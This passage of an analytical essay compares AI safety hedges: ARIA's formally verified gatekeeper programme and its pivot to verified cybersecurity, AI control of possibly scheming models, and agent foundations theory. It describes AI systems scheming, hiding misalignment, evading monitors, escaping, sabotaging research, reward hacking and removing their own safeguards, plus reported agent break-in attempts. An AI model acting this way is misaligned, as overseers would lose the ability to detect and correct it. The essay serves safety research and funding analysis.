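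Specifications have a similar weakness. If the AI in the grid example could also disconnect customers, it could meet its specification by cutting off the hospital, since a disconnected hospital no longer counts as demand. Whoever wrote the specification would have to anticipate this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable system starts optimising against it. Their main remedy is to specify less. Engineers already write precise rules for keeping a drone or a medical device within safe limits, and the backup design requires only that the system remain recoverable. AI tools could also look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. These approaches work best in fields where people already know what can go wrong.

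Critics also doubt that anyone can prove much about a frontier model itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) records the suspicion that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is probably impossible, and Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. Ammann largely agrees. The gatekeeper is meant to avoid this difficulty by checking what the model proposes rather than its internal workings.

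This only works if people can check the model's outputs. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit. Chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended to specify, and so are problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Much of what people now use AI for is similarly unsuitable. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about general AI when arguing that they matter. A developer could restrict its most capable models to checkable tasks, but it would give up a lot of revenue, and a competitor might not do the same.

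Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, and pointed to projects that would test the agenda, many of them funded by ARIA.

### The programme ARIA planned

Dalrymple published the first thesis in February 2024. It set out to refute three claims, each with its own demonstration:

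| Claim to refute | Planned demonstration | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools that let experts build world models and specifications | Continuing, with more money and a wider scope |
| An AI that provably met such a specification could not compete | A controller with proven safety limits that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Separate machine-learning programme cancelled |
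| Nobody would use such an AI | A real deployment in an important field | Second round for physical systems dropped in favour of cybersecurity |

Dalrymple's larger, political aim was for successful demonstrations to create a worldwide scientific consensus that people could get much of the benefit of powerful AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. According to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, the major players could then have an interest in committing to this approach, but only if it would make the world safe enough for unrestricted superhuman AI in under 15 years and yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

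ARIA funded 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, describes this branch of mathematics as a way to combine many kinds of model in one language. ARIA also funded nine teams to prepare applications, one of which resembled the grid example on a national scale. That project, SAGEflex, would work on AI agents that coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Network operators had not adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees, so the team set out to write rigorous specifications and a series of test problems.

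ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part through a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation. In 2025 it invited up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The winner would have worked from early 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027.

### The pivot

ARIA never made the £18 million grant and put the money into the tooling instead. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview of November 2025, Dalrymple explains that for a year every new frontier model had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities that the grant was meant to develop, such as finding proofs and building formal models, now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end with no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested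 stopping it, and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for water systems, power grids and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the open internet. ARIA would also release its tools as open source, so that AI companies could train models on them. Reward hacking is much harder against a proof checker than against software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

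ARIA then dropped the second round of applications in physical systems, for a different reason. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had wanted to show developers a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA describes as falsified. The existing application projects would run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

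The second thesis, from May 2026, gives up on the original political route for now. It says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will instead work on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Verifying software by hand was too laborious to do on a large scale, but ARIA is betting that AI can change this. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million call for this work, which pays some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight such projects.

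### Provable safety as a hedge after the pivot

ARIA said it cancelled the machine-learning grant because AI was getting better at the necessary work. It did not find that world models were too inaccurate or that proofs were impossible to obtain. Dickson had predicted that AI advances would come too late to help formal verification much, but ARIA's experience suggests otherwise for writing code and proofs.

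In making the pivot, ARIA also judged that spending £18 million on machine learning would add little to what AI companies were going to do anyway, and that the same sum would achieve more if spent on tools those companies had less reason to build. If ARIA was right, Δq in the value formula had fallen close to zero for the machine-learning work, even if *q* for provable safety had not. This is one funder's judgement, but the people who made it had good reason to want the original plan to succeed.

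The outlook for the ambitious version is worse than it was in 2024. A gatekeeper protects the world only from the AI behind it, so if the empirical methods fail, every developer of dangerous AI would have to use one. The programme's own leaders now think an agreement to do so is unlikely to come in time. The demonstrations that might have persuaded developers are also further away. Under its second thesis, the programme still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices, but only as the tools mature. Critics who doubted that a gatekeeper could run an important physical system at a competitive cost have not been proved right, but no gatekeeper has yet done so.

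Verified cybersecurity is a smaller hedge with a better chance of working. If OpenAI's agents had met formally verified defences when they tried to break into Hugging Face, their reasons for trying would not have mattered. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but says it is not really an AI safety agenda, though it can be part of one. Others in the same discussion reply that it would make powerful models harder to steal and would strengthen AI control. Verified security would do little against an AI that already has legitimate access to a system, or one that persuades a person to give it access.

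Even this version may not be fully independent of the empirical methods, because people have to trust the specification and the assumptions behind it, and AI will increasingly help write both. The second thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much AI can help with formal verification depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

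## The case for AI control

ARIA's gatekeepers would have needed a proof for every output they let through, which rules out most current uses of AI. With AI control, the developer instead assumes that its model may be misaligned, restricts what the model can access and what it can do unobserved, and keeps using it. This gives weaker assurance than a proof, but a developer can apply it to open-ended work such as programming and research.

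### Two lines of defence

The founding statement of AI control is *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an early 2024 essay from the non-profit Redwood Research. It addresses scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment and deliberately works to gain power. Developers can defend against scheming through alignment, which means making sure the model is not scheming, and control, which means making sure it could not cause a catastrophe even if it were. A catastrophe then happens only if both defences fail.

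A large company cannot guarantee that all its employees are loyal, so its security team limits the damage a disloyal one could do. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, applies the same thinking to AI in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), where he asks, "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?" The comparison has limits, because an AI agent may act much faster and on a much larger scale than any one person.

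Control also lets a developer evaluate safety by finding out what a model can do, rather than by judging its motives. Motives are hard to judge because a scheming model would behave well to win trust. Redwood Research considers evaluating control far easier than evaluating alignment, and roughly as hard as assessing a company's security against human attackers. However, this approach makes control depend on capability tests and, in practice, on trained monitors.

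### What its supporters expect from it

Control is meant to guard against undetected alignment failures, so its restrictions are in place before anyone sees a problem. A developer relying on control would have kept them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 unchanged whether its alignment tests showed misbehaviour in 0% of cases or 8%.

This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the restrictions in place. Redwood Research wants them to stay until there is an extremely solid argument that the model is aligned. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare Google DeepMind's version of AI control to a driving instructor with dual controls, and describe giving agents more permissions as their verified behaviour justifies it. That is a sensible way to deal with ordinary mistakes, but in a hidden failure the behaviour also looks good, so a company that relaxes its restrictions because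 of good behaviour gives up part of the hedge.

Supporters also point out that control needs no scientific breakthrough. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it funds control work partly for this reason and partly because researchers can develop and evaluate control measures on current models. Companies have started to use such measures. According to FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on the field's annual conference, OpenAI monitors its own coding agents, and a researcher from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. Google DeepMind has used a prototype monitor to review a million coding-agent tasks.

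These efforts show that companies can run such systems at scale. They are much weaker evidence that the systems would work against a scheming model. OpenAI had not observed any scheming, and most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitor flagged came from agents misunderstanding a task or being overeager to finish it.

The safety tax looks moderate. Redwood Research guesses that once AI has made a company work twice as fast, keeping the AI under control might take 10% of the company's resources. If losing a tenth of its resources slowed the company by a tenth, it would still work 1.8 times as fast as it did without AI. Redwood admits that such estimates are hard to make before anyone has seriously tried to control AI with few resources.

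Redwood Research also offers rough odds for a model that is scheming. If a developer's evaluations put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluations can fail. That would be a *q* of 80% to 95%, which is very high for a hedge. But it applies only to scheming models that control can still handle, and only if the developer does the work properly. Control's *q* over all failures of the empirical methods must be lower, and nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

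Control can also succeed by catching a model misbehaving. Redwood Research counts this as a win even if the model was scheming all along, because the developer would then have clear evidence of misalignment and a much stronger reason to shut the model down. Exposing a hidden failure would also help some of the other hedges.

The largest benefit supporters hope for is that untrusted AI systems, if developers can use them safely, could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. For these reasons, Redwood Research wants investment in control to be at least similar to investment in alignment. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, guesses that the best division of researchers among the essay's readers would be close to 50/50.

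### The capability limit

Nobody prominent in the field claims that control will work on arbitrarily powerful AI. Control depends on people, and weaker AI systems they trust, being able to check what the stronger system does. If the gap in ability becomes too wide, these checks provide little assurance. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) says that a misaligned, vastly superintelligent AI would probably evade oversight or escape.

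Redwood Research's case therefore depends on the order in which AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody takes precautions, useful enough to substantially reduce the risk from later AI (perhaps by making research 30 times faster), and too capable for any practical safeguards to control. Redwood expects the first two thresholds to come close together, because an AI that can plan, program and do research well enough to be that useful could also do a lot of harm. It expects the third to come later, leaving a period in which control is both necessary and possible.

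Part of the argument for that gap is that an AI vastly better than people at everything would have become useful enough at some earlier stage. An AI might still become vastly superhuman in one dangerous field, such as hacking or persuasion, before it was much good at safety research. Redwood Research thought this unlikely unless developers trained heavily for it, because such skills tend to improve with general ability, but acknowledged that it had few examples to judge from.

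*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that new models have abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Redwood Research expects control to fail against an AI whose hacking a human team could not match or understand even given months. The increase in discovered vulnerabilities does not show that level of skill, but it does suggest that the order of the thresholds is less certain than it looked in 2024.

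Because of this limit, control does not cover late failures in AI far more capable than people. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks control probably reduces risk for "moderately superintelligent" models too, though he admits the phrase is vague. For models beyond that, control adds nothing directly to the value formula and can contribute only through work done before the limit.

### Wentworth's objection

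In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth criticizes the plan on this point. His argument supposes that AI develops in two stages, first systems of roughly human ability and then superintelligence. He accepts that the earlier systems might scheme successfully, and considers probability estimates of 2% to 20% sensible. But he thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, and that the main job of the earlier AI is to work out how to align it.

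On this view, the most likely disaster is that a company asks its AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the AI produces research that looks right but is wrong. The company cannot test the research without building a superintelligence, so it trusts the research and goes ahead. Control would not help, because the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. A check for scheming could correctly find none and make the researchers more confident in the flawed research.

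Shlegeris replied under the post that it gave a reasonable account of control's limitations but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. Shlegeris argued that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research seems good in almost any scenario. Shlegeris also wants more work on getting useful research out of AI, but counts it as control only if the AI may be scheming. Eight months later, Wentworth observed that they had identified where they disagreed without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

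Another commenter put invented numbers on the two stages. Each row of this table after the first adds a billion dollars of spending:

| Extra spending | Chance of surviving early AI | Chance of surviving superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Aligning superintelligence | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of spending were worth billions. For a funder who has to choose, though, alignment adds 18 times as much. Even removing all the danger from early AI would raise the total to only 1%. The ranking depends heavily on assuming that superintelligence is the far more dangerous stage. If each stage carried a 10% risk and a billion dollars could halve either one, the two kinds of spending would be worth the same.

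The table also leaves out any improvement in the later odds from controlling early AI. If the controlled AI did enough sound research to raise the second figure from 1% to 2%, spending on control would bring the total to 1.9%, slightly more than spending on alignment. So for someone as pessimistic about superintelligence as this commenter, nearly all of control's value lies in the research it makes possible, which Wentworth expects to go wrong.

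A defender of control in the same discussion partly answered this by arguing that the controlled AI need not solve superintelligence alignment. It could instead help produce AI that is only somewhat more capable than people but trustworthy enough to take over their safety research. This is an easier target, and people would have a better chance of checking the result. A critic conceded that this improves the outlook, but replied that deciding when to trust such an AI without control would still raise open research questions. Wentworth's objection is weaker against this plan, though someone still has to recognise bad research that looks good.

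### Could control make things worse?

Companies could use controlled AI to build superintelligence faster. One critic of Shlegeris argued that, without an agreement to pause, safety research would never catch up, because capabilities research would get the same help from controlled AI. Casper and Mindermann warn more generally that the ability to oversee very capable AI has no special connection to safety, since developers can use it to push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. Shlegeris answers that the objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, which does not make it wrong, and that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be".

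In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit worries that control could deprive society of warnings. If a fairly weak AI went rogue in public, society would probably stop it and might then take the danger seriously. If control stops the same AI inside a company, Kulveit expects at most a bland statement that the safety systems worked as designed. Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back small floods. People feel safe enough to build houses by the river, so a flood too big for the dam does more damage.

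A supporter of control replied that most of the worst things an AI could do inside a company, such as sabotaging research, would never become public, and that without control no one would catch them. That seems right for sabotage but less clear for escapes, where Kulveit's public warning could happen. People still disagree about whether a company that caught its own model would tell anyone or stop using it. The break-in at Hugging Face, which METR and Redwood Research investigated jointly, had an outside victim, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do after privately stopping an attempt.

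One commenter on Wentworth's post also objected on moral grounds, calling large-scale control of unwilling AI systems potentially a moral horror, tolerable only if it would save the world. Supporters of control replied that the measures they favour mainly frustrate an AI's wish to take over, and that developers should also try to learn what AI systems want and pay them for their work.

### Whether AI companies would pay for it anyway

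A philanthropist might accept the case for control and still decline to fund it, because companies may do the work anyway. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind's safety researchers and Google's security teams have already built monitoring into the company's internal agents. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as working on control too. These companies have commercial reasons to build monitors, since one that might someday catch a scheming model can also catch an agent deleting someone's data by mistake. If companies will build these systems regardless, Δ*q* for outside money is small. ARIA made the same judgement about its machine-learning grant.

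The best reply is that companies have the most reason to pay for protection against today's problems. Speakers at the 2026 control conference noted that scheming causes little of today's misbehaviour, and that work on current risks does not fully apply to the conditions the field is preparing for. Outside funders could pay for research on the worst case, or for independent evaluators who check whether a company's safeguards work.

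Money might achieve less if spent on inventing more safeguards. The conference's opening talk raised the possibility that the field already has enough techniques and is limited instead by companies' willingness to give up some capability for safety. If so, a funder would do better to pay for outside scrutiny, or for campaigns to make companies use existing techniques, than for another technical team.

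### How long the bridge has to be

Supporters of AI control present it as an interim measure. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* calls it a safety buffer for the near to medium term, while researchers look for more reliable ways to align AI. Redwood Research says developers will eventually need to switch to methods that scale further, most obviously alignment good enough that models do not scheme.

The essay illustrates how long this could take. Suppose that developers need three months to set up control and other safety measures, and that the research that would make all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years without AI. An AI that made research 30 times faster would finish it in one year, for a total of 15 months. But Redwood Research thinks that if companies build more capable AI as fast as they can, the time between the first AI this useful and the first that nobody can control could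 easily be only six months or a year. Several speakers at the control conference used a fast forecast, with fully automated programming in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The forecasters think there is a 25% chance that progress will be at least this fast.

On these figures, control alone does not provide enough time. Redwood Research hopes that the leading companies will be one to three years ahead of their competitors and will use that lead to work on safety. It also hopes that the controlled AI will help governments enforce limits on everyone else. The essay recommends that companies not build AI they cannot control while weaker AI can still do the necessary work, and suggests that regulation or an international agreement could eventually require effective control.

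## The case for agent foundations research

A company that uses controlled AI to do alignment research still has to recognise results that look right but are wrong. Agent foundations researchers doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet, because nobody can say exactly what an aligned system would be. They want to define agents, goals, trust and concepts precisely enough to prove theorems about them, and eventually to develop a standard for judging any plan to align an AI far more capable than people.

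### What a successful test would have to show

To conclude from a sample of tests that a model has no hidden goal, a developer has to assume that something in the model stays the same and governs its behaviour everywhere. People usually call this the model's goal, but nobody knows whether a neural network has one goal or thousands of habits that look like one, or whether the goal would survive further learning. Without answers, a developer could run a million tests and not know which result would settle the question. For example, good goals and skill at spotting tests would explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% misbehaviour rate equally well.

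*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AISI, describes the same gap. Infinitely many functions fit a model's training data but differ on other inputs. Which one the model learns depends on biases in the training process that nobody can yet predict well.

An intelligent agent is also harder to test than a material such as steel, because the agent may change its behavior in response to being tested. A pattern that has held in every test can therefore break when the agent has a reason to break it.

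Control stops working once an AI becomes too capable for people to check. A theorem about agents in general would still apply to such an AI if the theorem's assumptions held. Agent foundations could therefore, in principle, serve as a hedge against late and hidden failures, which are the hardest for the other methods to address.

### Self-trust and Löb's theorem

An AI that can rewrite itself might remove its own safeguards. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) explains why this matters even if the developer never intends to allow self-modification. If the AI would drop its safety constraints given the chance, the developer is effectively its adversary and must never give it that chance.

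Researchers first studied the problem in formal logic, by considering an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. The agent must decide whether to build a faster successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule. This ought to be an easy decision. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, or there would be little point in building it, so it has to reason in general terms. The successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. If T proves an action safe, it is safe. So everything the successor does will be safe.

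The difficulty is the middle step, "if T proves it, then it is true". The agent acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove this step inside T as well. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed when that is possible:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

So T can establish the middle step only for actions that it can already prove safe directly. For all other actions, the agent cannot approve a successor that follows exactly the same rule as itself. A consistent T also cannot prove the step for every statement at once, because one of those statements is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove it.

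Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". If "P is false" is added to T as an axiom, the enlarged system can deduce that T does not prove P. But adding "P is false" causes a contradiction only if T proves P, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

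LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's inability to trust its successor the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013. The agent can get past it by giving its successor a weaker proof system that its own system can prove reliable. But the successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last. Another proposal is for the agent to accept a proof that a safety proof will exist, instead of proving safety directly.

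### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski argues that maximising expected value better describes how agents behave, and that proving safety properties of a whole system is more promising than proving every action safe.

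*Understanding Trust* applies this idea to updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent following either of the two most popular decision theories would refuse. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it seems to have no reason to rewrite itself.

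Demski and colleagues turn this intuition into three theorems. In the first, the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible situation in a single calculation. Any plan that involves self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some plan without it, so if the agent's reward depends only on that behaviour, self-modification can never be strictly better. The proof takes a few lines, but it shows little about trust, because the later agent makes no decisions of its own for the earlier one to trust. The theorem also requires the agent to plan further ahead than any real agent could.

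A more realistic agent decides about one situation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red too and get $5 instead of $10. The second theorem assumes that the agent never makes this kind of mistake.

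The third theorem is the most interesting because the agent can conclude that it has nothing to gain by modifying itself without knowing what it will do later. It knows only that its later actions will come from the same decision procedure. The proof-based agent could not draw this kind of conclusion about its successor. But the theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent has to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Each self-modification can also change the agent's response to only one situation. They call their results mathematical sketches.

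Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. In a second paper from 2025, Demski gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, instead of treating self-modification as a special action that always works. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces the chess-like assumption with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thinks updateless agents probably would not trust themselves in general, and the theorems rely on assumptions too strong to settle the question.

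Demski's recent work is closer to the problem of aligning AI. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research programme MATS, the work examines when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. It uses logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It improves these probabilities as it computes, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from it at limited risk. In Demski's model, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and a second represents the progress of AI. Demski writes in *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026) that the aim is to state formally when people can justifiably trust AI, and also describes using Claude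 for much of the mathematics.

### Natural latents

People who want to trust an AI also need to share concepts with it. An instruction to avoid harm is of little use if nothing in the AI's picture of the world corresponds to harm. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts with hidden variables, or latents, and Bob's may be nothing like Alice's. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

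Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that for someone who knows Λ, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The standard example is two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Either chunk is enough to measure the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately. A complete list of the molecules' positions and speeds in the first chunk would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct the list from the second chunk.

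Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Because of mediation, Bob's latent must contain everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because either part alone determines it.

They also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could even choose X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, X₁ alone must then determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

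The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In one worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, so seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

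If the assumptions hold, an AI's internal description of a gas would determine the temperature even if the AI used concepts that no human understands, or rebuilt its concepts as it learned. This could help with late failure, because instructions stated in terms of natural latents would keep their meaning as the AI became more capable.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also requires the agents to agree in their predictions about the two parts of the world, and a superhuman AI would often predict better than people do. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The paper's examples are gases, dice, coins and the like, and nobody has shown that harm or honesty is a natural latent of anything. If they are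 not, the converse theorem implies that people have no general guarantee that an AI's concepts contain them.

Sam Eisenstat reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 theory called condensation. *A Summary of Condensation* starts from the worry that there is no single right way to divide a model of the world into concepts. According to *Elementary Condensation*, Eisenstat's answer is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. Demski's review, *Condensation*, notes that the theory's goals and methods resemble Wentworth's. It is somewhat reassuring that two different sets of definitions lead to the same conclusion, though the researchers share many starting assumptions.

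### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy starts from learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can achieve with limited data and computation. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a map of the field, describes the goal as a single mathematical theory of agents that would cover both people and the AI systems people want, and would define what it means for two agents to be aligned. The theory would yield formal requirements for a training setup that produces aligned agents. An early obstacle is that standard Bayesian learners assume the true state of the world is among their hypotheses, which cannot be right for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so it can leave parts of the world unspecified. The agent then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. Researchers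 try to prove limits on the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available policy.

### MIRI's change of course

Most of the field's early work came from MIRI. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI concentrated on a new, engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020, Nate Soares of MIRI announced that this programme had "largely failed".

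In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and the field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Bourgon adds that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and that policymakers and the public had been more receptive to warnings. Bourgon also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should find ways to make people smarter before attempting any technical alignment work. A footnote in Bourgon's post gives the dissenting view that research is still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

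In mid-2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant and Demski. Commenters on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found this odd. The point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time for something, and one commenter asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on the problems it wanted the time for. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed.

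This should count against the field, though not decisively. If MIRI had worried only about time, it would have had good reason to keep the team while it campaigned for more. The decision suggests that some of the people who knew the work best also doubted that it would succeed even with more time. But the programme that MIRI said had failed was the engineering-heavy one, and MIRI's staff disagree about the theoretical work. Another employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency.

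The work continues on a small scale. Demski had been out of a job for over a month when writing *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), but later found grants and donations to cover 2025 and 2026. A new network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members but got relatively little. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts, lists conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, a fellowship called Dovetail, and new papers from Kosoy on infra-Bayesian decision-making and online learning. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on that topic. In 2024 Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. A few more researchers would therefore be a large increase, but this helps Δ*q* only if so few people could solve the problems.

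### Whether the theory will connect to neural networks

The results above are about agents with distinct parts, such as a proof system, a utility function or a well-defined set of latents. Developers do not build such parts into neural networks, and training may not produce them. Soares himself expects the first minds people make to be a mess of kludges with no clearly separate goal. *Seeking Collaborators* concedes that tiling results are still a long way from offering engineers any non-obvious advice.

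AISI wants to close this gap but says that much is missing. For example, theorists cannot fully explain even routine engineering choices, such as why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. The institute asks for guarantees about agents that could run on frontier-scale hardware, so that proofs apply to real systems rather than to idealized learners such as Solomonoff inductors, which no computer can run. It cites Kosoy's work as a possible starting point.

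A more serious problem for a hedge is that the theory might be unusable without interpretability. Suppose someone proves that honesty is a natural latent. A developer who wants a model to act on it still has to find what represents honesty inside the network. If interpretability has failed, the developer knows that the network represents honesty but cannot locate the representation, so the theory's *q* is close to zero in the worlds it was meant for.

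If Kosoy's programme succeeded, its training method would have proven results, so inspecting the finished network would be less important. But developers would have to change how they build AI, perhaps completely, and nobody knows how large a safety tax that would impose. Other researchers want to describe an AI's goals without reference to what the AI runs on. According to Shallow Review, they reason that probes and similar tools assume a particular kind of network and may not transfer if later AI uses something different, whereas a more abstract description might. Another MATS profile describes a quicker but more speculative idea of Demski's: guess what advice would follow from a finished theory and test it on today's models. If this worked, the theory could help before it was complete, but a guess tested on present models would have the same weakness as other empirical methods.

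Sceptics also think the field trusts elegant mathematics too much. They argue that people remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did, so a beautiful theorem about agents is weak evidence that real agents behave as it describes. Researchers can experiment on both humans and language models, so a theory of agency that predicts nothing about either shows no sign of being on the right track. These critics add that Wentworth's attempt to turn his theory quickly into something practical failed.

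Defenders reply that Turing's model of computation, information theory and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity began with careful thought rather than new experiments. The critics answer that scientists then tested those ideas and threw out the faulty versions. Alex Altair, who runs the Dovetail fellowship, accepts that a finished theory would have to make testable predictions about current systems. After more than three years of work, Altair does not yet have a theory with claims strong enough to test, and would not be surprised to need a few more years.

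The case for agent foundations research depends largely on whether agency follows simple rules. Early astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but they were closer to the truth than anyone who denied that planets follow a simple rule. Looking for simple rules has achieved much less on questions like what makes people happy or which companies will succeed. Richard Ngo once criticised treating intelligence like physics, which he called "rationality realism", but he has since adopted something close to that view, though others have not.

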